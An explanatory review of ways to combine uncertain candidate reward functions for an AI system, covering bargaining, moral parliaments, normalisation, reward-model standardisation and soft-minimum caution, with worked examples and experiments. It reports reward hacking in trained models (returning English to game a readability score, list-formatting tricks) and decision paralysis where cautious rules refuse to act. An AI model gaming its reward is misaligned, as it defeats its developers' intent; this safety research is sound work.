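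Candidates with diminishing returns get less from the split. Kıbrıs describes the European Union negotiating a tariff, between 0 and 1, with a country that wants to join. If both sides' benefits are linear in the tariff, they settle on 1/2. If the country's benefit is instead the square root of the tariff, they settle on 1/3. Armstrong thinks human values have diminishing returns, so a candidate that captures them accurately would get less than an equally probable linear candidate.

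Weights also determine whether duplicate candidates affect the choice. Suppose someone adds an exact duplicate of the third candidate and gives all four candidates equal weight. The product is then 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 for B and 8 × 2 × 1 × 1 = 16 for C, so the duplicate changes the choice. If the original and the duplicate instead share the third candidate's old probability, the choice stays the same, because their exponents add up to the old one. This works only if the designers recognise the copies. Ten reward models with nearly the same training may count as one candidate or as ten, and the formula doesn't determine which.

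The disagreement point is harder to choose, because the negotiation is only a metaphor and there is no fact about what would happen if it broke down. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several options, including doing nothing, a lottery in which each party gets its first choice with a probability equal to its weight, and each party's worst score from any available action.

The last option can go badly wrong when a useless action is available. In the running example, the worst available scores are (0, 0, −6), and the rule chooses C. Adding a useless action that scores (0, 0, −100) lowers the disagreement point to those scores. The gains from A become (12, 3, 94), with a product of 3,384, while C's product is 1,616. The system therefore chooses A, although the third candidate rates it as harmful. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt raise the same worry about a grant-maker, whose choice among good applications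 should not depend on a pointless one. They suggest taking the worst scores only from Pareto-optimal options.

A badly chosen disagreement point can even let a very unlikely candidate determine the choice. Suppose one candidate has 99 per cent of the weight and scores actions A and B at 1 and 0, while the other has 1 per cent and scores them at 0 and 1. If disagreement would give the first candidate −1,000 and the second −1, the weighted product selects B, which the unlikely candidate scores higher. Switching from A to B lowers the first candidate's gain over disagreement by only about a thousandth, from 1,001 to 1,000, but doubles the second candidate's gain from 1 to 2.

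### A parliament of candidates

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a looser version of the negotiation, the moral parliament, and developed it with Toby Ord. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) sets it out in detail. Each moral theory gets delegates in an imaginary parliament in proportion to its probability. The delegates negotiate, trade votes and propose compromises before voting.

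Newberry and Ord prefer proportional-chances voting, in which an option with 30 per cent of the votes has a 30 per cent chance of winning. Even a large majority then has a reason to bargain with a small minority, because every vote against the majority raises the chance of an outcome it dislikes. To avoid picking an option with very little support, they have the delegates negotiate as if a lottery will decide, but the option with the most votes wins.

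In the running example, each candidate has a third of the delegates. The first two candidates score A highest and the third scores B highest, so without negotiation A gets two thirds of the votes and wins. Under the supposed lottery, the first candidate's delegates expect 9 points and the third candidate's delegates expect −3.33. If both groups switch to C, their expectations rise to 9.33 and −1.33, and C wins with two thirds of the votes. The second candidate's delegates are slightly worse off, but they can't block the deal.

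Without C, there would be no such deal and A would win. The Nash solution would choose B, because it lets any party refuse a loss. The parliament encourages compromise but doesn't guarantee any party a minimum outcome.

Newberry and Ord argue that averaging also makes compromises difficult to choose. If two extreme options score (10, 0) and (0, 10) and a compromise scores (4, 4), no weights rank the compromise first, because one of the extremes always has a weighted average of at least 5. The Nash product ranks the compromise above either extreme, but if lotteries are available, it ranks a coin toss between the extremes higher still, because the expected gains are (5, 5).

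The parliament's weakness is that its verdicts are hard to calculate. Newberry and Ord imagine Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams, and lentil curry. She has 40 per cent confidence in a theory that counts only human welfare and divides the rest among three theories that count against eating pork, one of which also counts against eating clams. They conclude that her parliament would most plausibly recommend the curry, since no delegate strongly objects to it. That seems reasonable, but it is a judgement about how imaginary delegates would negotiate, and a program would need explicit rules.

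Voting can also produce cycles. Suppose three equally likely theories rank three options as X, Y, Z; as Y, Z, X; and as Z, X, Y. Two thirds of the delegates prefer X to Y, two thirds prefer Y to Z, and two thirds prefer Z to X. A system that makes these choices one at a time could make a series of decisions that every theory considers worse than some other series.

### Deciding issues together or separately

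Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that the Nash solution has a related problem. In their example, Jenny must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to spend a budget on helping homeless people or on reducing the risk of human extinction. She thinks two moral theories are equally likely. Under the first, reducing extinction risk matters a lot, and killing one person is slightly better than letting two die. Under the second, not killing matters a lot, and helping homeless people is slightly better than reducing extinction risk.

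| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | (10, −10) | (9, 9) |
| Help homeless people | (−9, −9) | (−10, 10) |

If Jenny settles both issues together, the Nash solution is to let two die and reduce extinction risk. Each theory then gets its preferred option only on the issue where its stakes are higher, and both score 9. If she settles the issues separately, the Nash solution is to toss a coin for each. The four combinations are then equally likely, and each theory's expected score is 0.

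Averaging gives the (9, 9) result either way, if the two theories' scores are comparable. A bargaining system needs to consider many decisions at once to find such trades, and Newberry and Ord concede that a single negotiation over a whole lifetime of choices would be intractable. *Wheeling and dealing* (Plant, 2022) explores a variant that gives each theory a share of the person's resources to bargain with.

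In a 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged bargaining inferior to at least one version of averaging, partly because of this sensitivity to how one groups decisions and partly because of how the rule treats luck. The published version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), calls it an open question which is better.

### For and against geometric averaging

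A weighted geometric mean over uncertain possibilities is also called a geometric expectation. *Should we maximize the Geometric Expectation of Utility?* discusses replacing expected utility with it. One argument for this comes from repeated bets. Suppose a coin toss multiplies someone's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6. The average multiplier is 1.05, but the geometric mean is about 0.95, so someone who keeps betting everything will almost certainly end up poorer. Another argument is that few people would accept a 51 per cent chance of creating a second populated Earth in return for a 49 per cent chance of destroying this one. The gamble has a higher expected value than refusing it, but its geometric expectation is zero.

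The argument from repeated bets doesn't carry over to candidate rewards, because whichever candidate is true stays true for every decision. The intuition about extinction carries over better, since it concerns a single irreversible choice. But that intuition is about chance outcomes, and the Nash solution takes the ordinary average over those and applies the geometric mean only to the candidates.

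As a result, the Nash product penalises gambles surprisingly little. Consider an action that scores (106, 104, 102) if a coin lands heads and (−90, −100, −100) if it lands tails. Its expected scores are (8, 2, 1), so the Nash product ranks it level with C, even though tails would be terrible according to every candidate. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt make this objection with the example of a donor who wants to split a budget between two charities. The rule ranks splitting the budget level with tossing a suitably weighted coin to decide which charity gets everything. Most people who like splitting would reject that ranking.

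Another difficulty is that an outcome with zero utility makes the whole geometric expectation zero, however unlikely the outcome is. A tiny error in one candidate's score can therefore greatly change how an action is rated. If an action gains 0.001 under a candidate with a probability of one in a million, that candidate multiplies the weighted product by 0.999993, which barely changes it. If the gain is exactly 0, the product is 0 and the action is rated no better than doing nothing.

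One commenter objects that a geometric expectation of utility makes no sense, because utility is by definition the quantity whose ordinary expectation a consistent agent maximises. The post's author replies that the word can also mean how good an outcome is, a meaning that leaves open how to deal with uncertainty. As in the earlier dispute over whether the soft minimum counts the same caution twice, the answer depends on what the candidates' scores measure.

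The geometric mean also violates the independence axiom of expected utility theory, under which mixing the same extra possibility into two options shouldn't change which is better. *Geometric Rationality is Not VNM Rational*, part of a series by Scott Garrabrant, defends the violation with an example. Alice prefers to live in Atlanta and her husband Bob in Boston, but there is an 80 per cent chance that Bob will get a job in California, which he would like most of all. Suppose Atlanta is worth 4 to Alice and 1 to Bob, Boston 2 and 3, and California 2 and 10. Without the chance of California, Boston is better, because the product of their values is 6, against 4 for Atlanta. With it, Atlanta becomes the better fallback, because the product of their expected values is 2.4 × 8.2 = 19.7, against 2 × 8.6 = 17.2 for Boston.

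If the job falls through, a critic might expect the couple to pay to switch back to Boston, and so lose money through inconsistency. The essay's answer is that they would keep to the plan, because Atlanta compensates Alice for the good prospects Bob had when they made it. This answer is coherent for two people but less convincing for candidate rewards, because only one candidate is true and the others have no claim to compensation.

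### Which Goodhart effects bargaining reduces

Bargaining is most useful when one candidate would otherwise dominate because its numbers are large. *Respecting your Local Preferences* describes a person torn between saving the world and playing video games. The person faces five situations, in which effort ranges from one to five times as useful. The part of the person that wants to save the world has two thirds of the weight. Its scores include an enormous multiplier, but this doesn't change which plan has the highest weighted product. That plan is to work in the three situations where effort is most useful and play in the other two. Maximising an average of the raw scores would leave no time for games.

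Scale invariance removes the effect of exaggeration only when a candidate exaggerates the reward of every action by the same factor. If the first candidate wrongly gives a single action 1,000 and the others give it 1 each, the product is 1,000 and the action easily beats C. The minimum is safer here because it would still choose B.

Even so, the geometric mean limits independent errors much better than the average does. In the earlier model with five candidates and Pareto errors, the one-in-a-million error is about 10 for the geometric mean, compared with 4 for the minimum and 450 for the average. At one in a trillion, the geometric mean's error rises only to about 51. These figures assume that the errors are always positive. A negative error that puts an action below the default for one candidate rules out that action, even if it is a good one.

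Bargaining does nothing about errors that all the candidates share. J's product is 576, far above C's 16.

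## Whether the candidates can be put on a common scale

Adding a constant to all of a candidate reward's scores, or multiplying them all by a positive number, leaves its ranking of options unchanged, including its ranking of gambles. The zero point and scale of the scores are therefore arbitrary. Unlike the Nash product, the average, the minimum and the soft minimum depend on them, though not all in the same way.

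### What each rule depends on

Suppose we add 10 to every score of the third candidate in the running example. A becomes (12, 3, 4), B becomes (3, 2, 12) and N becomes (0, 0, 10). The minimum now ranks A above B, by 3 to 2. The average still ranks A first, because every action's average rises by 3.33. As Armstrong notes in *intertheoretic utility comparison simple theory*, shifts do not affect how a weighted sum ranks actions, but changes of unit can. If we instead double the third candidate's original scores, A averages 1 and B averages 3, so the average ranks B first.

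Doubling a candidate's scores has the same effect on the average as doubling its weight relative to the others. Designers who estimate the probabilities carefully but set the units arbitrarily have therefore not really chosen the weights. The soft minimum has the same problem with the zero point. Adding k to a candidate's scores multiplies its term in the sum by exp(−k/T), so adding 10 at T = 1 has the same effect as cutting its relative weight by a factor of about 22,000. A then has the higher soft minimum, 3.79 to 2.79.

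The minimum's guarantee doesn't depend on the candidates' units if they all give the default a score of 0. Multiplying a candidate's scores by a positive number can't turn a gain into a loss, so the floor of 0 still holds. The units affect only the choice among safe actions, such as B and C. Maximising the average always requires common units, because it involves weighing gains under one candidate against losses under another.

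### Four ways to set the zero and the unit

Each method in the table rescales a candidate's scores using only that candidate's own numbers. "Best", "worst" and "mean" refer to the candidate's scores across the available actions, and the last three columns give the averages across the three candidates.

| Method | Normalised score | A | B | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | (u − worst) / (best − worst) | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.25 |
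| Best against average | (u − mean) / (best − mean) | 0.20 | 0.32 | −0.52 |
| Variance | (u − mean) / standard deviation | 0.36 | 0.29 | −0.64 |
| Gain over a default | (u − default) / (best − default) | −0.33 | 0.64 | 0 |

The average picks A under two of these methods and B under the other two, even with only three actions and no disagreement about the probabilities. The minimum picks B under all four.

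That makes the minimum look more robust than it is. Under the range method, the scores are (1, 1, 0) for A, (0.25, 0.67, 1) for B and (0, 0, 0.75) for N. A and N both have a minimum of 0, although A is harmful and N is neutral under the third candidate. Now add an action with original scores of (6, 1.5, −2). Its normalised scores are (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), so its minimum is higher than B's and the system chooses it, even though it is worse than doing nothing under the third candidate. Because the range method moves each candidate's zero from the default to its worst action, maximising the minimum no longer guarantees an action that every candidate scores at least as high as the default.

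Armstrong's *Normalising utility as willingness to pay* interprets most of these methods as measuring how much utility an agent maximising a candidate would give up to control every decision. The methods differ in what would otherwise determine those decisions. In the range method, it is an enemy trying to minimise the candidate's score; in best against average, a random process; and in gain over a default, the default action. Variance does not fit this interpretation because it depends on squared scores. On this reading, gain over a default seems the most natural choice for a cautious system, because the system could actually take the default action.

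Armstrong had long preferred normalising by best against average, but in *Best utility normalisation method to date?* he lists problems with the random process used for the average. It could pick random outputs or random outcomes, and randomly typing "A" is far more likely than typing a longer command. It isn't clear how to count an option that leads to twenty further choices. The process also includes actions that aren't sensible under any candidate.

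Variance normalisation has a similar counting problem. If we add a second way of doing nothing to the running example, with scores of (0, 0, 0), the option with the highest average changes from A to B. Duplicates don't affect the range method, because they change neither the best score nor the worst.

Armstrong's replacement is a random dictator, which picks a candidate at random according to the candidates' probabilities and then takes the option that scores highest under that candidate. Each candidate's zero is its expected score under this lottery, and its unit is the difference between that expected score and its best score. In the running example, the lottery picks A with probability 2/3 and B with probability 1/3. The units are then 3 points for the first candidate, 0.33 for the second and 5.33 for the third. On the new scale, A wins with an average of 0.5 against −1 for B.

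The first two candidates agree, so they get small units, which makes their scores count for more. Armstrong calls this double counting. If two candidates have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and reward entirely different things, the more likely one has 81 times the influence of the other instead of 9 times. He mentions some obvious fixes, but all have problems with continuity.

### Equal say

Moral philosophers have looked for a principle that would settle which method to use. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, start from the idea that two moral theories with the same probability should have an "equal say" in decisions. They tentatively conclude that variance normalisation captures this best.

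They reject using the gap between a candidate's best and mean scores as its unit, because this treats mirror-image candidates differently. Suppose one candidate scores 99 actions at 0 and one at −100, while another scores 99 at 0 and one at 100. The first has a best score of 0 and a mean of −1, so its unit is 1 point. The second has a best score of 100 and a mean of 1, so its unit is 99 points. A gap of 100 points is therefore 100 units for the first candidate but only about 1 for the second. Designers who worry about rare disasters might welcome this bias towards the first candidate, but they would do better to choose it openly.

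Their objection to the range method involves Sophie, who has 99 per cent confidence in a form of utilitarianism and 1 per cent in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. The utilitarian scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. A murderer comes to her door, and a lie would save her family. Lying would lose the whole of the absolutist theory's range, while saving four lives, say, would gain only a five-billionth of the utilitarian range. The method therefore requires Sophie to tell the truth, and would do so even if her confidence in the absolutist theory were only 0.000001 per cent. It gives far too much influence to a candidate that sorts actions into just two classes.

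The first argument for variance is geometric. A candidate's scores for n actions are the coordinates of a point in n-dimensional space. Candidates that are indifferent among all the actions lie on a line, and such candidates never affect a decision, so distance from the line is a plausible measure of influence. The nearest point on the line gives every action the candidate's mean score, which makes the distance

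√( Σ (u − mean)² )

This distance is proportional to the standard deviation, so equal distances mean equal variances. The result depends on using ordinary straight-line distance. If distance is instead the largest gap in any one coordinate, the same argument supports the range method.

The second argument is based on voting power. Before anyone knows how probability is divided among the theories, a tiny increase in any theory's share should improve the expected decision by the same amount, measured on that theory's own normalised scale. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove that only variance normalisation meets this condition.

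They also report the objection that one can be unfair to a person but not to a theory. One can't be unfair to a candidate reward either, so ignorance is a better reason to give the candidates equal influence here. If nothing in the evidence shows which candidate has larger stakes, arbitrary units should not determine which has more influence.

Candidate rewards have one advantage over moral theories, which some philosophers think can never be compared. All the candidates extend the same learned reward, so designers could match their scores in familiar situations, where they agree. But this may do little to make their scores comparable in other situations. For example, average and total utilitarianism agree about worlds with one person. If we match their scores on those worlds, making everyone in a world of eight billion one unit happier adds 1 to the average score and eight billion to the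 total score, so total utilitarianism determines almost every decision. If we match them on worlds with 10¹⁰⁰ people instead, average utilitarianism determines almost every decision.

### What a strong search does to the scale

Suppose the system finds a new action that scores (0, 0, −1,000). No sensible rule would choose it. But under the range method, the third candidate's scale now runs from −1,000 to 2, which raises its normalised score for A from 0 to 0.992. A's lowest normalised score is now 0.992, while B's is still 0.25, so the minimum rule switches to A. A catastrophe that the system will never cause has stretched the third candidate's scale so far that ordinary harm barely lowers its normalised score. The best-against-average and variance methods fail in the same way, and under all three methods, averaging the candidates' normalised scores also favours A.

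This action does not affect gain over a default, because it changes neither the default nor any candidate's best score. An extremely high score does affect it. If the new action instead scores (−1,000, −1,000, 1,000), the third candidate's unit becomes 1,000 points, and A falls only 0.006 below the default on that candidate's scale. A then has a higher average than B, 0.66 to 0.31, and a higher soft minimum at T = 1. B still has the higher strict minimum, though it is only 0.002, because the default is still zero and A's lowest score is below it.

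Strong optimisation makes such stretching likely, and each candidate's unit then depends on its worst errors. Designers can prevent this by fixing the units on a set of familiar actions before the search begins. But an absurdly high score is then not scaled down, and it can dominate the average.

The system can normalise the candidates within each decision or across all the decisions it might face. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call these narrow and broad methods. With only two actions available, narrow versions of the range, best-against-average and variance methods all reduce to a weighted vote, since each candidate has just one gap between its scores for the two actions and the method makes every gap the same size. The voting cycles from the bargaining discussion then return. Narrow methods also make every decision equally important to every candidate.

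The broad version avoids both problems but needs a probability for every set of options the system might face. The three philosophers propose using the decision-maker's original beliefs, so that the scale does not shift with experience. They accept that this would be hard to apply, but say they are describing what makes a choice right, not giving a procedure for choosing.

Keeping the scale fixed also has a drawback, which a commenter raised with Armstrong. Suppose a candidate that counts total lives has 1 point at stake in a small universe and 999 in a large one, and the two are equally likely. Its expected stake is 500, so normalisation divides its scores by 500. Its stake is then about 2 if the universe turns out to be large, but only 0.002 if it is small, which leaves the candidate with almost no influence. Armstrong suggested normalising separately for each possible size. That keeps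 the stake at 1 in both cases, but a point then counts for less in a large universe. He left the question open.

### Standardising reward models

The same difficulties arise with trained reward models, usually because the rewards have different units. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training method, samples several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. When there are several rewards, the basic version adds the raw scores and standardises the total to get the training signal. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) shows that the reward that varies most then has the most influence on this signal. If two unrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the signal are 0.20 and 0.98. Standardising each reward before adding them makes both correlations 0.71.

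They tested this on English-to-Japanese translation, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. With a small Llama model, basic GRPO raised readability from 0.67 to 0.90 while accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example the model returned simple English instead of Japanese and scored 0.99 for readability. A separate language model used as judge preferred the trained model's translations to the original model's only 35.6 per cent of the time. When the researchers standardised each reward separately, that share rose to 68.8 per cent.

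*GDPO* (2026) also normalises each reward before adding them, and reports better format and correctness when models call software tools. *Two is better than one* (2026) does the same with a reward between 0 and 1 and a second reward based on the model's certainty. Combining the two before normalising reduced accuracy in its experiments, and the certainty reward then had about ten times as much effect on training as the other.

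These methods normalise only within the answers to one prompt. If eight answers are all harmless and their harmlessness scores differ by a hundredth of a point, standardisation gives those trivial differences as much influence as a real difference in helpfulness.

A broader alternative is to standardise each reward on held-out data. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) computes each reward's mean and standard deviation from the starting model's answers to a set of validation prompts, then keeps both fixed during training. It avoids running estimates because they fluctuate as the model changes, a problem *K-Score* (2026) also notes. But the fixed estimates describe only the starting model's answers. If a reward had a mean near 0 and a standard deviation of 2 on those answers, and the model later produces an answer that scores 1,000, that answer's standardised score is about 500. Running estimates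 would shrink that score, but they would also shrink the ordinary differences between answers.

### The log-sigmoid transform

Most reward models learn from pairs of answers. Under the usual Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a person prefers one answer to another is σ(r − r′), where r and r′ are the answers' scores and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the sigmoid function. Only score differences between answers to the same prompt matter, so the zero is arbitrary and can vary from prompt to prompt. The unit is meaningful, but a score difference measures how reliably people prefer one answer to the other, not how much better that answer is.

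Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, set the zero with a reference answer that counts as good enough. The transformed reward is

log σ(r − r_ref)

Each transformed reward is the logarithm of the probability that a person would prefer the new answer to the reference. Adding the logarithms corresponds to multiplying the probabilities, so if judgements of an answer's different properties are independent, the sum of the transformed rewards is the logarithm of the probability that the answer beats the reference on every property.

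For example, one answer has a 90 per cent chance of beating the reference on helpfulness and the same chance on harmlessness. Another has chances of 45 and 99 per cent. Each answer's raw rewards add up to 4.39. The chance of beating both references is 81 per cent for the first answer and about 45 per cent for the second, so the transformed sum is clearly higher for the first.

The transform is close to 0 for very good answers and falls almost in a straight line for bad ones, so a high score on one property can't make up for a large failure on another. In the running example, with N as the reference, the transformed sums are −0.30 for B, −2.08 for N and −6.05 for A. Since no term in the sum can be above 0, any action that beats N must score at least −1.95 under every candidate. The soft minimum at T = 1 has a higher floor of −1.1. With n candidates, the floor of the transformed sum is −log(2ⁿ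 − 1), which drops by about 0.7 with each extra candidate.

The independence assumption is doubtful for candidates that learned from the same data. If ten near-copies of one reward model each give an answer a 90 per cent chance, the formula puts its overall chance at 35 per cent, although the true figure may be close to 90.

The choice of reference also affects how much weight each reward gets. A low reference is easy to beat, so that reward soon stops mattering and training concentrates on the others. For harmlessness, Wang and colleagues used variations of "I can't answer that" as the reference. For helpfulness, they sampled 64 answers to each prompt from the starting model and used the estimated 85th percentile, lowering it to the 75th percentile or the median when they combined the two rewards. Using a reference of 0 for every prompt gave worse results than using the raw reward.

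In experiments with a small PaLM 2 model, transformed rewards gave higher win rates than raw ones at every distance from the starting model, whether used singly or combined. The trained models also relied less on tricks such as formatting everything as a list or telling users to consult a professional. The transformed combination also did better when the system only picked the best of up to 191 samples from the starting model, which leaves little room to exploit the reward's flaws. This suggests that requiring success on both properties helped in itself.

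Later work is less favourable. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a two-billion-parameter Gemma model on a single reward and compared several ways of transforming that reward. The table gives the share of comparisons, corrected for length, in which another language model preferred the trained model's response to the starting model's. An unchanged model would score 50 per cent.

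| Reward used in training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Standardised with running mean and standard deviation | 0.03% |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% |
| Range, with running best and worst | 67.0% |
| Sigmoid, σ(r − r_ref) | 70.8% |

The log-sigmoid transform avoided the collapse seen with the raw reward, but its win rate on the test set still fell as the reward kept rising. Standardisation did not help, as expected with a single reward, because changing the zero and the unit does not change which answer the reward prefers. Fu and colleagues conclude that rewards should be bounded and should level off gradually. They did not combine several rewards, so their result doesn't count against using the log-sigmoid to require success on every property.

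Averaging the candidates after applying their preferred transform, the plain sigmoid, would also work poorly. The sigmoid is bounded below as well as above, so a disaster scores barely lower than a moderate loss. An action that scores (12, 12, −1,000) relative to the default has an average sigmoid of 0.67, against 0.5 for doing nothing, so the system would choose it. With the log-sigmoid, the same action scores about −1,000 and the system would reject it.

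## How cautious the rule should be, and when it stops acting

Even when all candidate rewards share an agreed scale, the minimum rule can be too cautious to be useful. Adding a candidate can lower an action's minimum score but never raise it. Suppose each candidate independently has a 5 per cent chance of rating a good action below the default, which would block it. With n candidates, the probability that none blocks the action is 0.95ⁿ, which is 0.60 for 10 candidates and 0.08 for 50.

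A system with many good options can tolerate more candidates before it stops acting. If it has 100 equally good actions, and the errors are independent across actions, about eight of them escape a veto with 50 candidates. With 200 candidates, the chance that even one does is about 0.35 per cent. Vetoes are rarer if the candidates make the same mistakes, but the minimum then protects less against Goodhart's law, because only independent errors are hard to exploit.

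When the minimum rule rejects every action, the system does nothing, which may itself be bad. In a test case from Armstrong's *AI, learn to be conservative, then learn to be less so*, a vase on a conveyor belt will smash unless the agent takes it off. If even one candidate reward treats moving the vase as damage, the rule leaves it on the belt to smash. The rule still meets its guarantee of an outcome no worse than the default, because the vase smashes by default too.

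*A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important* (Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert) calls this decision paralysis and says it might be "a feature rather than a bug", because it can show when to ask a human. *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making* (Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, 2022) suggests asking when the cautious rule vetoes the choice that a plain sum would make and leaves no other usable plan. If B were unavailable in the running example, a system using the soft minimum at T = 1 would ask about A but, as with the earlier proposal for an overseer, not about J. Steve Byrnes makes a similar suggestion in *Conservatism in neocortex-like AGIs*, comparing the AI to a human assistant who, when torn, does only what is clearly good in every respect or stops to ask. But a strict minimum over 50 candidates would veto 92 per cent of good actions, so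 the overseer could end up making most of the decisions.

If the candidates share a fixed total weight, a longer list doesn't by itself stop the soft minimum from acting, because each candidate has less power to block an action. Suppose the candidates are equally likely, T = 1, and all but one score an action at 2. With 10 candidates, the remaining one blocks the action only if it scores it below about −2.2. The threshold falls to about −3.8 with 50 candidates and −6.8 with 1,000. If 5 per cent of a very long list give the action the same low score and the rest still score it at 2, the action is blocked only if that low score is below about −2.9.

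### Choosing the temperature

In the running example, the soft minimum is higher for B up to about T = 40 and higher for A from about T = 41. At T = 40 it is 2.331 for B and 2.328 for A, and at T = 41 it is 2.331 for B and 2.344 for A. If B is unavailable, the system does nothing below about T = 8.2 and chooses A above that. A designer who picked T = 20 after seeing the system choose B might be surprised that it chooses A when B is unavailable.

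These temperatures are meaningful only once the designers have fixed the units of the scores. The soft minimum with its sign reversed is known in finance as the entropic risk measure. *Entropic Risk Constrained Soft-Robust Policy Optimization* (2020) notes that this measure is not positively homogeneous, which means that doubling every outcome need not double the risk. At T = 10, for example, the soft minimum of A is 0.46, but doubling A's scores to (24, 6, −12) changes it to −2.78. The system would therefore choose A over doing nothing but reject a plan with twice the gains and losses. This extra caution may be sensible if the doubling reflects larger stakes, but it is a mistake if only the units have changed.

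One way to choose T is to start from the largest loss the designers would tolerate. The soft guarantee limits the loss to T log(1/p) when the true candidate has probability p, so a tolerated loss of L gives

T = L / log(1/p)

For L = 5, T is about 4.6 with three equally likely candidates and about 1.3 with 50, because each of the 50 has less weight and protecting it requires a lower temperature. At T = 1.3, if 49 candidates score an action at 2, the remaining one can block it only by scoring it below −4.7. The chance of paralysis then depends on how often candidates give good actions very bad scores, rather than scores just below zero. If each candidate gives a good action such a bad score 0.5 per cent of the time, the probability that none of the 50 does so is 0.78.

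With unequal weights, designers also have to choose the least likely candidate they want to protect. Extending the same limit to a candidate with a probability of one in a thousand requires a T of about 0.72.

Designers could instead ask which gambles they would accept. Suppose they would only just accept an action that gains 10 under one of two equally likely candidates and loses 5 under the other. The soft minimum for this action is zero when T is about 10.4. But if they want no gain under one candidate, however large, to make up for a loss of 5 under the other, they need T = 7.2. They could easily give both answers without noticing the conflict.

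A third option is to tune T on cases where the right answer is known. *INSIGHT* (2025) did something like this for a robot that has to decide when to ask for help. It combined scores from the steps of an episode with a log-sum-exp, the same kind of formula as the soft minimum, but used it to approximate a maximum. It chose a sharpness of 6.0 because this came close to a maximum while keeping training stable. A sharp setting was justified because one step that needs help is enough to make an episode fail.

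*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tuned a different temperature, which controls how strongly a robot favours the highest-scoring of 75 possible actions. Without steering, the robot completed 43.8 per cent of tasks safely. Intermediate settings raised this by about 8 to 9 percentage points, but very soft selection lost most of that gain. No single setting was best on both of the paper's measures for every type of scoring error. Although this temperature applies to actions rather than candidate rewards, the result suggests that a temperature tuned for one kind of error may not suit another.

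T is also hard to tune because the candidate rewards mostly agree in familiar situations, where the minimum, the soft minimum and the average choose the same action whatever the value of T. Useful test cases have to include conflicts between candidates that people have already settled, such as faces with the wrong caption. Designers usually have no such cases for the unfamiliar situations that matter most.

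The formula matters as well as the temperature. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) softens a maximum by averaging the scores, weighting each score u in proportion to exp(αu), where α sets the sharpness. Reversing the sign of the exponent gives a soft minimum. With α = 1, scores of (0, 2) then give 0.24, but scores of (0, 3) give only 0.14, so raising a score can lower the result, which never happens with the log-sum-exp version.

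### Experiments with soft maximin

Smith and colleagues used small learning agents to test several ways of softening a minimum. Each objective had its own score x, which a formula transformed before the agent added up the results. The table shows each formula and its values for a gain of 3 and a loss of 3.

| Function | Formula | Gain of 3 | Loss of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential loss aversion (ELA) | 1 − exp(−x) | 0.95 | −19.1 |
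| Split-function exp-log loss aversion (SFELLA) | ln(x + 1) for gains, 1 − exp(−x) for losses | 1.39 | −19.1 |
| Linear-exponential loss aversion (LELA) | x + 1 − exp(−x) | 3.95 | −22.1 |
| Squared error based alignment (SEBA) | x for performance, −x² for alignment | 3 | −9 |

ELA is the exponential rule that matches the soft minimum, here at T = 1, and SFELLA is the version that applies a logarithm to gains. Under SFELLA, it takes a gain of about 594 to offset a loss of 2, and about 190 million to offset a loss of 3.

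They compared these functions with a plain sum and with a thresholded method from earlier work by Peter Vamplew and colleagues. The thresholded method first raises the alignment objective to a set level and only then maximises performance. The agents worked in four gridworlds:

- In BreakableBottles, the agent delivers two bottles along a corridor. If it carries both at once, it has a 10 per cent chance of dropping one on each tile along the way, and a dropped bottle breaks.
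- UnbreakableBottles is the same, except that the agent can pick up a dropped bottle.
- In Sokoban, a box blocks the way to the goal. The agent can push it into a corner, which is quick but irreversible, or take longer and push it aside reversibly.
- In Doors, the agent can take a long corridor or a shortcut through doors, which it should close behind it.

The agent received a performance reward for finishing quickly and an alignment penalty for side effects. The researchers judged it by a third score, hidden from the agent, which imposed larger penalties for the damage left at the end. Each agent learned for 5,000 episodes and then ran for another 100 with learning switched off. The researchers repeated every condition 100 times. The table shows the average hidden score during learning, then the average after it.

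| Gridworld | SFELLA | Thresholded method | Plain sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| BreakableBottles | 6.54 / 36.00 | 1.81 / 36.00 | 1.48 / 27.42 |
| UnbreakableBottles | 27.99 / 43.64 | 27.09 / 43.63 | 28.76 / 43.70 |
| Doors | 4.38 / 43.00 | 3.87 / 43.00 | −0.47 / 25.00 |
| Sokoban | −10.29 / 4.36 | 10.76 / 40.00 | −14.97 / −4.00 |

SFELLA learned faster than the thresholded method in three gridworlds and did equally well afterwards. In BreakableBottles, the thresholded agent sometimes stopped making progress around episode 2,000 and caught up only around episode 4,000. It stalled because, while it was still exploring, every action that would have finished the task carried too much risk of a broken bottle. This decision paralysis occurred with only two objectives. SFELLA's smooth function avoided it by always giving some weight to performance.

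Doors shows how the transform changes the choice. Closing the doors takes eight moves and earns 43 for performance, while leaving them open takes six and earns 45 with an alignment penalty of 1. The plain sum is therefore higher with the doors open, by 44 to 43. SFELLA turns 43 and 45 into 3.78 and 3.83, so the two extra moves barely lower the score, while leaving the doors open lowers it by 1.72. ELA scores both trips at almost exactly 1 for performance, so the agent has hardly any reason to hurry. ELA's average during learning was −9.33, the worst of the functions that Smith and colleagues reported for Doors, and it beat the thresholded method only in BreakableBottles.

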